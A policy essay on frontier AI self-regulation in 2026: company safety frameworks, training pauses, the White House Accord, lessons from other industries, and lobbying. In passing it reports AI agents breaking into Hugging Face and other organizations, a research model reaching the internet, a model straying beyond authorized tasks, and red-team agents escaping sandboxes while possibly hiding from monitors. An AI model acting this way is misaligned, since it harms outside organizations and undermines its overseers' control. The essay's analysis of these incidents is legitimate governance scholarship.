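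But OpenAI decides whether all four conditions are met, and it stands to gain if they are. The condition on overall risk becomes easier to meet each time a company loosens its safeguards. The first company to drop a safeguard creates a new danger, but later ones can say they add only a little to an existing one. The promise to remain more protective than a rival isn't much help either if the rival has almost no safeguards. Ayobami objected that a similar clause, already in version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy, could make safety decisions "reactive and strategic". He wanted governments to make these decisions, arguing that companies in a race can't be trusted to make them alone.

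In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the capabilities the framework tracks, which made it optional to test a model for its potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many problems of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but he didn't think that excused OpenAI from testing for them.

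A company can also weaken a promise without changing its wording, by requiring the same tests but giving testers much less time to find problems. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's revision of its framework came shortly after reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its policy dropped its promise to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outstripped its ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to a Semafor report from that month. The company replaced the promise with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. California's law was already in force, but it allows such revisions.

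*AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if a careful developer paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. This second argument is stronger than a complaint about lost sales, because the public could end up worse off if Anthropic paused for a year and its customers moved to a less careful company.

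But almost any leading developer can make the same argument. It rests on Anthropic's judgment that it is more careful than its rivals, and a company is poorly placed to judge this about itself. A promise to pause that applies only when the company has a comfortable lead is also easy to keep. Such a promise matters most when rivals are close, because that is when pausing is expensive and managers most want to avoid it.

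Thomas, a law student who favors supervised self-regulation, was too generous in concluding that competition had left Anthropic with no choice. The company's revenue for July to September 2026 was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, and a company growing that fast could have withstood some delay. But he is right that the incentive to drop the promise would have been much weaker if the same rule had bound every rival. Dropping the promise openly also had some merit. If Anthropic had kept the pledge in its policy without intending to honor it, officials might have counted on a pause that would never come.

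### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic dropped its pledge, both companies began pausing parts of their work. Most of the paused work involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Agents learn to use computers through this training, so they can also cause trouble during it.

| Company and month | What stopped | For how long | What came before |
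|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July; Astra approached the Critical level |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | The same |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during tests |
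| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model gained limited internet access |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized tasks in internal tests |

Anthropic described its halt in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date its largest run resumed. It is less certain that GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, because that claim comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September.

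OpenAI's account of its August pause is hard to reconcile with the order of events. According to Fortune, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published the same day, began with the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra, and said that both had added urgency to the company's work. Both probably mattered. OpenAI might have slowed down because of Astra alone, since its framework called for that, but it had already had to explain a break-in that the victim had made public.

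The case for self-regulation rests mainly on Astra and GPT-6.1. Astra hadn't been involved in the Hugging Face incident and had no public victims. OpenAI tested it, applied its own threshold and slowed down, and a White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. With GPT-6.1, OpenAI apparently dropped a planned release because of a fault that only its own tests had revealed. Companies sometimes act on bad results before anyone is hurt, so the frameworks are more than public relations.

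Still, OpenAI's response to Astra was milder than the word "pause" suggests. It stopped one kind of training for two weeks and kept the largest run on hold, but Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes the company as saying that it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations. It began selling the model in September, less than a month after saying that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI might have finished the necessary safeguards in that time, but it decided for itself when they were good enough, and it needed the revenue.

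Anthropic's halt is better described as a reaction to incidents, since it came after the company's models had breached real organizations. OpenAI's September pause was also a reaction, but a faster one. It began around the time the research model got online, several days before the company publicly reported the incident. Journalists, senators and customers were already watching OpenAI closely by then, so the pause is a poor guide to what the company would do if it expected nobody to find out.

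The written pledges don't explain these pauses well. Anthropic paused some of its work six months after deleting its promise to pause, while OpenAI, which had kept its commitment, paused both after an incident and when a model approached a threshold. Embarrassment and fear of regulation explain at least as much as the frameworks do. The timing may also have helped, since both companies slowed down in August and each risked losing less ground than if it had paused alone.

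OpenAI was earning roughly $40 billion a year. If a new model would add 10% to that, and each day without training delayed the model by a day, the two training pauses, 25 days in all, cost about $270 million in revenue. That is 2.5% of OpenAI's reported operating loss for a single quarter. On the same assumptions, releasing a model on 17 November instead of in October cost between $190 million and $520 million, depending on the day in October that OpenAI had planned for. The true cost may have been far lower, since GPT-6.2 brought no visible rise in revenue in its first two weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI also used some of the time to move resources into safety work. The pauses show that a developer will accept a delay of a few weeks, but they are weak evidence about a delay of six months, which at the same rate would cost $2 billion and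 could let a rival pull ahead.

Outsiders also know only about the pauses that companies announce. If a company's test results required a pause and its managers continued anyway, the public record would look the same as if the tests had found nothing. So even a long list of pauses can't show how often companies keep their promises.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October. The company first had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI said it had fixed these flaws and found no easy way agents could have reached the internet while hiding from its monitors.

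OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened and a day after METR and Redwood published their findings. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every weakness affecting the safeguards on its live systems, but they had not verified the repairs. The company therefore decided when to pause, which tests to run and when the results were good enough to resume. The exercise found real faults, which is to its credit, but an independent check before the restart would have given outsiders a better reason to trust the repairs.

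### The White House Accord

On 29 September, while OpenAI's training was still paused, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page Accord. Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to ensure that they don't break into other systems. Each also agreed to have an internal team check these controls, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the Accord as voluntary.

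The Accord is part of a broader policy that relies on voluntary cooperation. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system under which the government could examine frontier models before their release, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains. In October he created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and gave it 120 days to report on the technology's risks and opportunities. The signatories left open the possibility of regulation, writing that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

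An outside auditor is an improvement on the promises of 2023, which let companies assess their own compliance. The Accord also covers the main American rivals on equal terms, which partly answers Anthropic's objection to unilateral commitments, but it does not cover Chinese developers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it does not create a common auditor or a single testing method either. One company could therefore hire a more lenient auditor than another, and both would still comply.

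For two months the Accord had no public timetable. On 3 December, officials met the six companies and announced the first dates, listed in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the technical controls. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. In a softer promise than the others, the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day.

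The timetable is fast compared with regulation. If the companies keep to it, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires independent audits. But an auditor hired in December will have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. The companies are to write those standards themselves. They agreed to coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). Thomas noted in April that xAI was the only major frontier developer outside that group.

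As of early December 2026, none of the deadlines has passed, so it is too soon to say whether the companies are complying. When the audits begin, the auditors will report to each company's own board committee. If an auditor finds that a company's monitoring doesn't work, the Accord doesn't require anyone to tell the government or the public.

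## How self-regulation has worked in other industries

The six companies that signed the Accord are writing their own minimum standards and hiring their own auditors. Companies in other industries have policed themselves for decades, and researchers and official investigators have studied how well it worked. American chemical makers, nuclear operators, stockbrokers and Boeing each had a different arrangement. The results range from an apparently dramatic improvement in safety to two crashes of Boeing aircraft that killed 346 people.

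### Chemicals: a code without penalties

A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Americans' opinion of the chemical industry sank over the following years, and polls found that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. It covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and let each company decide how much to cut. Companies graded their own progress every year. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but never did in the program's first decade.

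American plants must report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could check whether members improved. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with non-members across 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996. It weighted each chemical by its toxicity and judged each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant once the study controlled for lasting differences between companies. The evidence that membership did harm is therefore weaker than the evidence that it didn't help.

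The comparison is difficult because companies choose whether to join. If those that find it hardest to clean up are keenest to join, the program will look worse than it is. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an early version of Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's research, uses Dow Chemical to explain a way around this. Suppose local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care then costs Dow less, because it has to do some of the work anyway, but the pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly change emissions at Dow's plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger can therefore use such pressures to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining, provided Dow doesn't carry its improvements from one plant to the other.

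*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) applied this method to 3,278 plants and estimated that members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the program. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset nearly four years of that decline. This may be because, as King and Lenox had suggested, membership can act as a "smoke screen" that makes dirty companies look like clean ones, which relieves the pressure on them to improve.

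The program seems to have done better on accidents than on pollution. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership made accidents 69% less likely, although another statistical method gave an effect less than a quarter as large. A likely explanation for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while the neighbors breathe the emissions. An AI industry code might similarly do more to stop agents from deleting customers' files than to stop them from attacking third parties.

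From 2005 the trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, required outside certification, which should have made it harder to join and do nothing. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no detectable effect on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no detectable effect on accidents. These results are discouraging for the White House Accord, which also relies on outside auditors and has no penalties. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports a 6% cut in hazardous air pollutants since 2017, but without a comparison to non-members, that figure is weak evidence that the program works.

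### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a board made up mainly of utility chief executives. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it. The federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, still enforces the law, while INPO judges plants against its own stricter standards.

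In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill examined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it inspects nuclear plants. About 20 people spend two weeks at each site every two years. A third are permanent inspectors, and a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months. The rest are peers from other companies who join for a single inspection. INPO then grades the site from 1 (best) to 5. At a private yearly meeting, INPO's president reveals all the grades to the chief executives. An executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 triggers a shutdown.

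A bad grade also costs a company money. Members let INPO share its evaluations with their mutual insurer, and the results affect their premiums, according to INPO's own chapter in NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). If a company still won't fix a serious problem, INPO can go to the company's board of directors and then suspend the company's membership. INPO must also make sure the NRC learns of any breach of federal rules that a company hasn't reported. King and Lenox noted that INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

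The political scientist Joseph Rees gave the best-known explanation for why competitors' executives accept all this. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), he argued that after Three Mile Island each operator's future depended on the conduct of the others, because another meltdown anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant. The federal Price-Anderson Act also ties reactor operators together financially by requiring all of them to help pay for a major accident at any one plant once that plant's insurance runs out. Devanney, who blogs about nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and credits it with the industry's quick response.

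INPO says American plants now perform at record levels, with accident rates and radiation doses near all-time lows. It is hard to know how much of this is due to INPO, because every operator joined, leaving no non-members to compare with, and the NRC was inspecting the same plants throughout. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent some serious failures. *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, a repost of what appears to be a government review, describes how the owners of the Salem and Millstone plants had long left safety problems uncorrected before shutting the plants down over violations of NRC rules.

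The public can't check INPO's work because its reports are confidential. A citizens' group, Retire Nine Mile One, complained about this to a senator. INPO replies that plant staff speak frankly to inspectors only because the reports stay private. That is a fair point, but secrecy is easier to accept when a public regulator can send in its own inspectors.

### Securities: compulsory membership

American stockbrokers compete much more fiercely than nuclear operators do, and by law they must join their industry body. Brokerage firms and their registered representatives belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization with more than 3,000 member firms. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq also write and enforce rules for their members. All three work under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency that has supervised such bodies since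 1934.

According to Thomas, FINRA drafts a rule and the SEC approves it, usually within a few months. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, but the SEC can reverse them within 60 days. FINRA examines its members and can fine them, make them repay customers, or bar them from the business permanently. A firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. Members' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, so it can hire people without waiting for Congress.

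Even so, FINRA and its predecessor have missed serious misconduct. In the early 1990s, Nasdaq dealers quoted prices in eighths of a dollar but avoided the odd eighths on many stocks, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide and let them profit at investors' expense. Two academics exposed the pattern in 1994 using trading data, before the dealers' regulator had acted on it. The SEC then required more public representation on the regulator's governing board. Bernard Madoff, a former Nasdaq chairman, ran a vast fraud until 2008 while his brokerage was a FINRA member. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite years of tips, so direct government regulation might not have caught him sooner.

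From 2004, the SEC let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary program. The SEC's chairman ended the program in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed", after banks such as Bear Stearns had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices could hurt them.

### Boeing: employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it lets some of the manufacturers' employees approve designs on its behalf. The Deepwater Horizon commission listed this practice alongside the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as an example of industries policing themselves. By the time Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it chose these employees itself, and they reported to its managers.

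While hurrying to match a new Airbus model, Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings led to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA relied partly on Boeing employees authorized to act as its representatives. A House committee reported in 2020 that several of these representatives had known of a simulator test in which a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the result catastrophic. The FAA never heard about the test. In an internal Boeing survey in 2016, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

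Delegation wasn't the only cause. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and a company can deceive a regulator under any system. The FAA had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. Congress therefore kept the practice in its 2020 reform but required the FAA to approve the representatives individually. INPO and the FAA both use industry staff for their expertise, but INPO's visiting peers inspect other companies, while Boeing's representatives judged the work of the employer that paid and promoted them.

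### Would the same conditions hold for AI?

| | Cost of defying the rules | Public regulator in reserve | Does one company's failure hurt the others? | Who can see performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Possible expulsion from a trade association | Enforces pollution law, but not the code | Yes, through reputation | Anyone can see emissions |
| Nuclear power | Peer pressure, higher premiums, suspension | Can shut a plant | Yes, through reputation and shared liability | Peers, insurer and regulator |
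| Securities | Fines or a ban from the business | Can overrule the industry body and bring its own cases | Partly | FINRA and the SEC, with gaps |
| Boeing | FAA can refuse or withdraw approval | Can ground a plane, but relied on Boeing for information | Little; its main rival gained | Mostly Boeing |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Mainly reputation under the Accord | State attorneys general and the European Commission | Partly | Mostly the developer |

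A self-regulatory body's power to expel companies only matters if they need to be members. A broker expelled from FINRA loses its business, but a developer expelled from the Frontier Model Forum could keep selling its models. A self-regulatory body for AI would need control over something developers can't do without, such as the right to sell in the United States.

Frontier AI developers have public regulators, but the American ones are weaker than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). None has standing power to halt a frontier model on safety grounds the way the NRC can halt a reactor.

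A shared fate is less useful for self-regulation than Rees's argument might suggest. Chemical companies had one too, since the public blamed all of them for Bhopal, yet many of them still left the work of improving safety to others. King and Lenox pointed out that the companies shared a reputation, which a trade association can protect by improving the industry's image instead of its conduct. AI developers are in a similar position. A catastrophe could bring harsh regulation for all of them, but after a smaller accident customers may move to a rival. Nuclear operators were less tempted to leave safety to others because regulation limited competition between them, so a cautious operator had less to lose.

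AI developers' safety performance is also harder to measure. A regulator can measure a chemical plant's emissions every year, but AI catastrophes are too rare to use as a yearly measure, and developers don't publish comparable counts of near misses. An industry body could start by collecting these counts, such as how often agents left their test environments per thousand hours of testing. The chemical industry's record suggests that such data wouldn't change developers' behavior without penalties, but it would let outsiders see whether the body was working.

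### A supervised body for AI developers

Thomas proposes something like FINRA for AI developers. Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every company above set thresholds for measures such as computing power, revenue or research spending to join one industry body. He suggests the Frontier Model Forum as that body. The Forum can't yet compel anyone to follow a standard, but under the proposal it could, and the agency would have the final say over its rules and penalties.

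Each company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors whom the agency approves. Developers would pay for the body through fees and lend it safety researchers to help write the audit rules. Suppose Halden's new model scores above a threshold on a test for help with biological weapons. Halden would have to run more tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to add safeguards or hold the model back. If it released the model anyway, the body could suspend the model, fine Halden and, in an extreme case, bar the company from the industry. Thomas would also let the agency sue if the body failed to act.

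This design has an advantage for Halden that voluntary schemes can't offer, because its rivals would have to run the same tests. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compared ways to improve developers' security and judged that a voluntary industry certificate would give companies weaker reasons to take part than either of the government-run schemes it considered. Another proposal that Thomas discusses would have companies join competing private bodies in return for protection from lawsuits. If one member's lapse cost the whole body its government certification, every member would lose that protection. This would deliberately create the mutual dependence that Rees saw in nuclear power, but it would work poorly in a body with very few members, where there is little peer pressure.

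The most serious objection to Thomas's plan is regulatory capture, in which the rules come to serve the companies. He replies that every form of regulation runs this risk, and that developers already gain influence through lobbying, which is less open than a formal process would be. He also doubts that large developers could use safety rules to keep out newcomers, because training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars and compliance would add comparatively little. This last reply is convincing, but it answers only part of the objection. A common rulebook stops Halden from undercutting its rivals, yet all of them would gain from lax rules, much as all the Nasdaq dealers gained from wide price gaps. Perhaps a dozen members could also reach such an understanding more easily than 3,000 could. Thomas recommends strong independent directors, whistleblower protection and an agency willing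 to intervene. The agency would also need enough engineers of its own to avoid relying on developers as the FAA relied on Boeing.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, because a court may treat an agreement among competitors to delay their products as a cartel, even if safety was the motive. King and Lenox noted that antitrust rules often limit how far a trade association can punish members for breaking a collective agreement. A statute would solve this for AI, as it has for FINRA, by making coordination on standards lawful under public supervision. The supervising agency would still have to watch for delays that mainly protect members' prices.

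The Constitution also limits how much government power Congress can delegate to a private body, which is why Thomas gives the agency the final decision on penalties. This requirement could slow enforcement. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. An AI body might face the same restriction when it wanted to remove a dangerous developer quickly.

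Compulsory membership stops American companies from staying out, and Congress could extend it to foreign companies that sell in the United States. It would do much less about a Chinese developer that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. American developers could then object, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, that restraint makes little sense while rivals continue. The strength of that argument depends on how closely the outsider's models compete with theirs, which the agency would have to judge for itself rather than rely on its members' claims.

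On the Effective Altruism Forum, where he posts as Mark, Thomas acknowledged that he had yet to specify many details of the plan. But he is optimistic about its politics, because developers want federal law to preempt state AI laws, safety advocates want binding rules, and he thinks each side could give the other what it wants. Such a bargain would depend heavily on the order of events. If Congress preempted the state laws first and left the new body's powers for later, developers would already have what they wanted and could spend their money on blocking the rest.

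## Lobbying and election spending

If a law makes Halden keep its reviewers, Halden can obey the law, break it or try to change it. Lobbying is legal, and if it succeeds, inspectors have no breach to find. Companies can advise the officials who write the rules, get bills rewritten, ask for vetoes, move decisions to a friendlier level of government, push back start dates and help elect sympathetic politicians. Between 2024 and 2026 the AI industry and its allies used all of these methods. They won some important changes but lost a vote in the US Senate by 99 to 1.

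### When influence becomes capture

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, define regulatory capture as an outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A law that companies helped to write therefore isn't capture unless it goes against the public interest.

According to the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory of regulatory capture, established companies welcome overly strict rules because newcomers can't afford to comply. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition that also covers rules that are too weak or go unenforced, underfunded agencies, and poor federal policies that displace better state ones. People who accuse AI companies of capture use both versions. Critics say Halden wants to escape regulation when it fights a rule and to shut out competitors when it supports one, so its position is little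 evidence of whether the rule is good.

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy from universities, government and civil society. Fifteen of them described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying, ten mentioned influence through academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control over the information that officials see. The experts mostly feared that regulatory capture would lead to weak regulation or none. The interviews are a good guide to what informed outsiders worry about. However, they don't measure how often the influence works, and the group didn't include experts from industry.

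In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 249 instances of 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture in 100 news articles, often alongside the claim that regulation stifles innovation. They caution that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. Journalists also hear more about lawsuits and public statements than about private meetings, so news coverage may misrepresent which mechanisms companies use most.

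### What lobbying buys

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2016) estimated how much lobbying affected American energy legislation in 2007 and 2008. The study covered 538 policies, and only 45 became law. Kang tracked individual policies rather than bills because Congress often moves a provision from one bill to another. For instance, a tax credit for solar power failed in an energy bill but later passed as part of the bank bailout.

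Kang estimated that a group of companies had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance of becoming law by 1.2 percentage points, even if nobody lobbied against it. Opposing lobbying cancelled out about 20% of the direct effects. But the estimated returns still averaged 137% to 152%, because the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a group. Raising the chance of gaining $500 million by 1.2 percentage points is worth $6 million, twice the amount spent.

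The same arithmetic applies to Halden. If a rule on human reviewers would cost it $667 million, lowering the rule's chance of passing by 1.2 points is worth $8 million. Halden could lose nearly every such fight and still make money by lobbying. This explains why an industry keeps spending after repeated defeats, and why heavy spending is poor evidence that lobbyists are succeeding.

American disclosure reports give a group's total spending but don't divide it among policies, so Kang's estimate assumes that groups spend on each policy until another dollar would no longer pay off. If companies lobby partly out of habit, the estimated returns could be wrong. In an article for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) also noted that the mere presence of interest groups might keep some policies off the agenda, and left their effect on the content of bills to future research. AI companies may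 gain more from these kinds of influence than from changing a finished proposal's chance of passing.

### Supplying expertise

An official who wants to know whether an automatic filter could replace Halden's reviewers will probably have to ask Halden. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that fast innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources make AI especially prone to regulatory capture, because lawmakers who recognize their own ignorance turn to companies with a stake in the answer. But excluding the companies would leave officials with even less information. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and funding research from outside the industry, so that officials have other sources of information.

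Some of the industry expertise offered in the debate over state AI laws is hard to check. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, estimated that replacing state AI laws with a single federal rule would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lawmakers who quote the estimate are relying on assumptions about adoption and productivity made by one side of the dispute.

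Companies took part in drafting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how providers can comply with the AI Act. Birhane and colleagues cite a complaint that each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. That pattern is consistent with industry influence but doesn't prove that companies caused the changes.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract lobbying from doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies whose work AI threatens, as well as from AI companies. This is a good argument against giving one agency power over every use of AI. It is a much weaker argument against an agency that deals only with catastrophic risk, because such an agency could do little to protect a law firm from competition.

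### Rewriting and vetoing state bills

California's first attempt to regulate frontier developers was SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required safety testing of some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought it, arguing that it would chill the AI economy (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

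Wiener's second attempt became SB 53, which doesn't require a model to pass a test before release. The veto of SB 1047 therefore delayed regulation by a year and also changed its form, from a condition on release to a duty of conduct. It is harder to say whether the veto was regulatory capture. The industry clearly tried to influence the decision, but people who think SB 1047 was a bad bill would say the public gained from the veto.

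A company seeking a veto has to persuade only one person, but that person may refuse. In Connecticut, CCIA opposed a broad AI bill in committee and then asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto it, warning of fragmented regulation, but he signed it in 2026.

In Utah, pressure from the federal government may have been decisive in defeating an AI safety bill. State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican and former Google sales manager, proposed the bill, which would have made large frontier developers publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator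 in the Republican primary in June, with 69.5% of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act after Elon Musk's company xAI and the US Justice Department both sued over it. The act mainly covered AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, rather than the development of frontier models. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based on giving people notice, in May 2026, before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but it doesn't show that Colorado would have kept the original law without them.

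### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI didn't support SB 53 until after Newsom had signed it. On 21 August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model getting past another company's security and reaching its confidential data. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development. The proposal addressed a gap in SB 53, which had not required anyone to report the Hugging Face break-in.

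*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, who warned that the new duties could create a "moat" around OpenAI, though he accepted that they might be necessary. Smaller developers would have to pay for staff, monitoring and review committees that OpenAI could already afford. OpenAI had made a similar argument a year earlier, when it was asking for fewer state requirements, writing to Newsom that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

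The fear that the amendments would harm start-ups seems exaggerated. If they kept SB 53's revenue threshold, a start-up would be exempt until it was already a large company. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also points out that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades.

More plausibly, OpenAI wanted its large rivals to bear costs it already bore. The company said its new controls had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But this motive wouldn't make the rule a bad one. In the two-company game described earlier, a purely selfish Halden that had to keep its own reviewers would still want the law to cover its rival, and the public would benefit from that law too.

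OpenAI's sincerity is harder to judge. It made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, leaving lawmakers little time to act. By then it had backed the New York and Illinois laws, which are stricter than California's, so its support for regulation was more than a reaction to one embarrassing month. But in the same year its president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to an election group that wanted light federal rules to override the state laws. Although he gave the money personally, lawmakers had reason to wonder which position the company would defend when a bill came to a vote.

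### Moving the decision to Washington

In 2025, Republicans in Washington began pushing for a federal law that would preempt the state laws and could free developers from several sets of duties at once.

Senator Ted Cruz proposed using a large budget bill to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Supporters then tried and failed to attach preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

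President Trump tried a different approach to limiting state AI laws in December 2025 with Executive Order 14365. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and federal funding. It directed the Justice Department to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026).

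In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress to preempt state AI laws with a "minimally burdensome" national standard. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the White House opposed creating a new federal rulemaking body for AI and favored existing regulators and industry-led standards. States would have kept their general laws, such as those on consumer protection. But if Congress had adopted the framework as written, it could have removed the states' frontier rules without assigning any federal agency to replace them.

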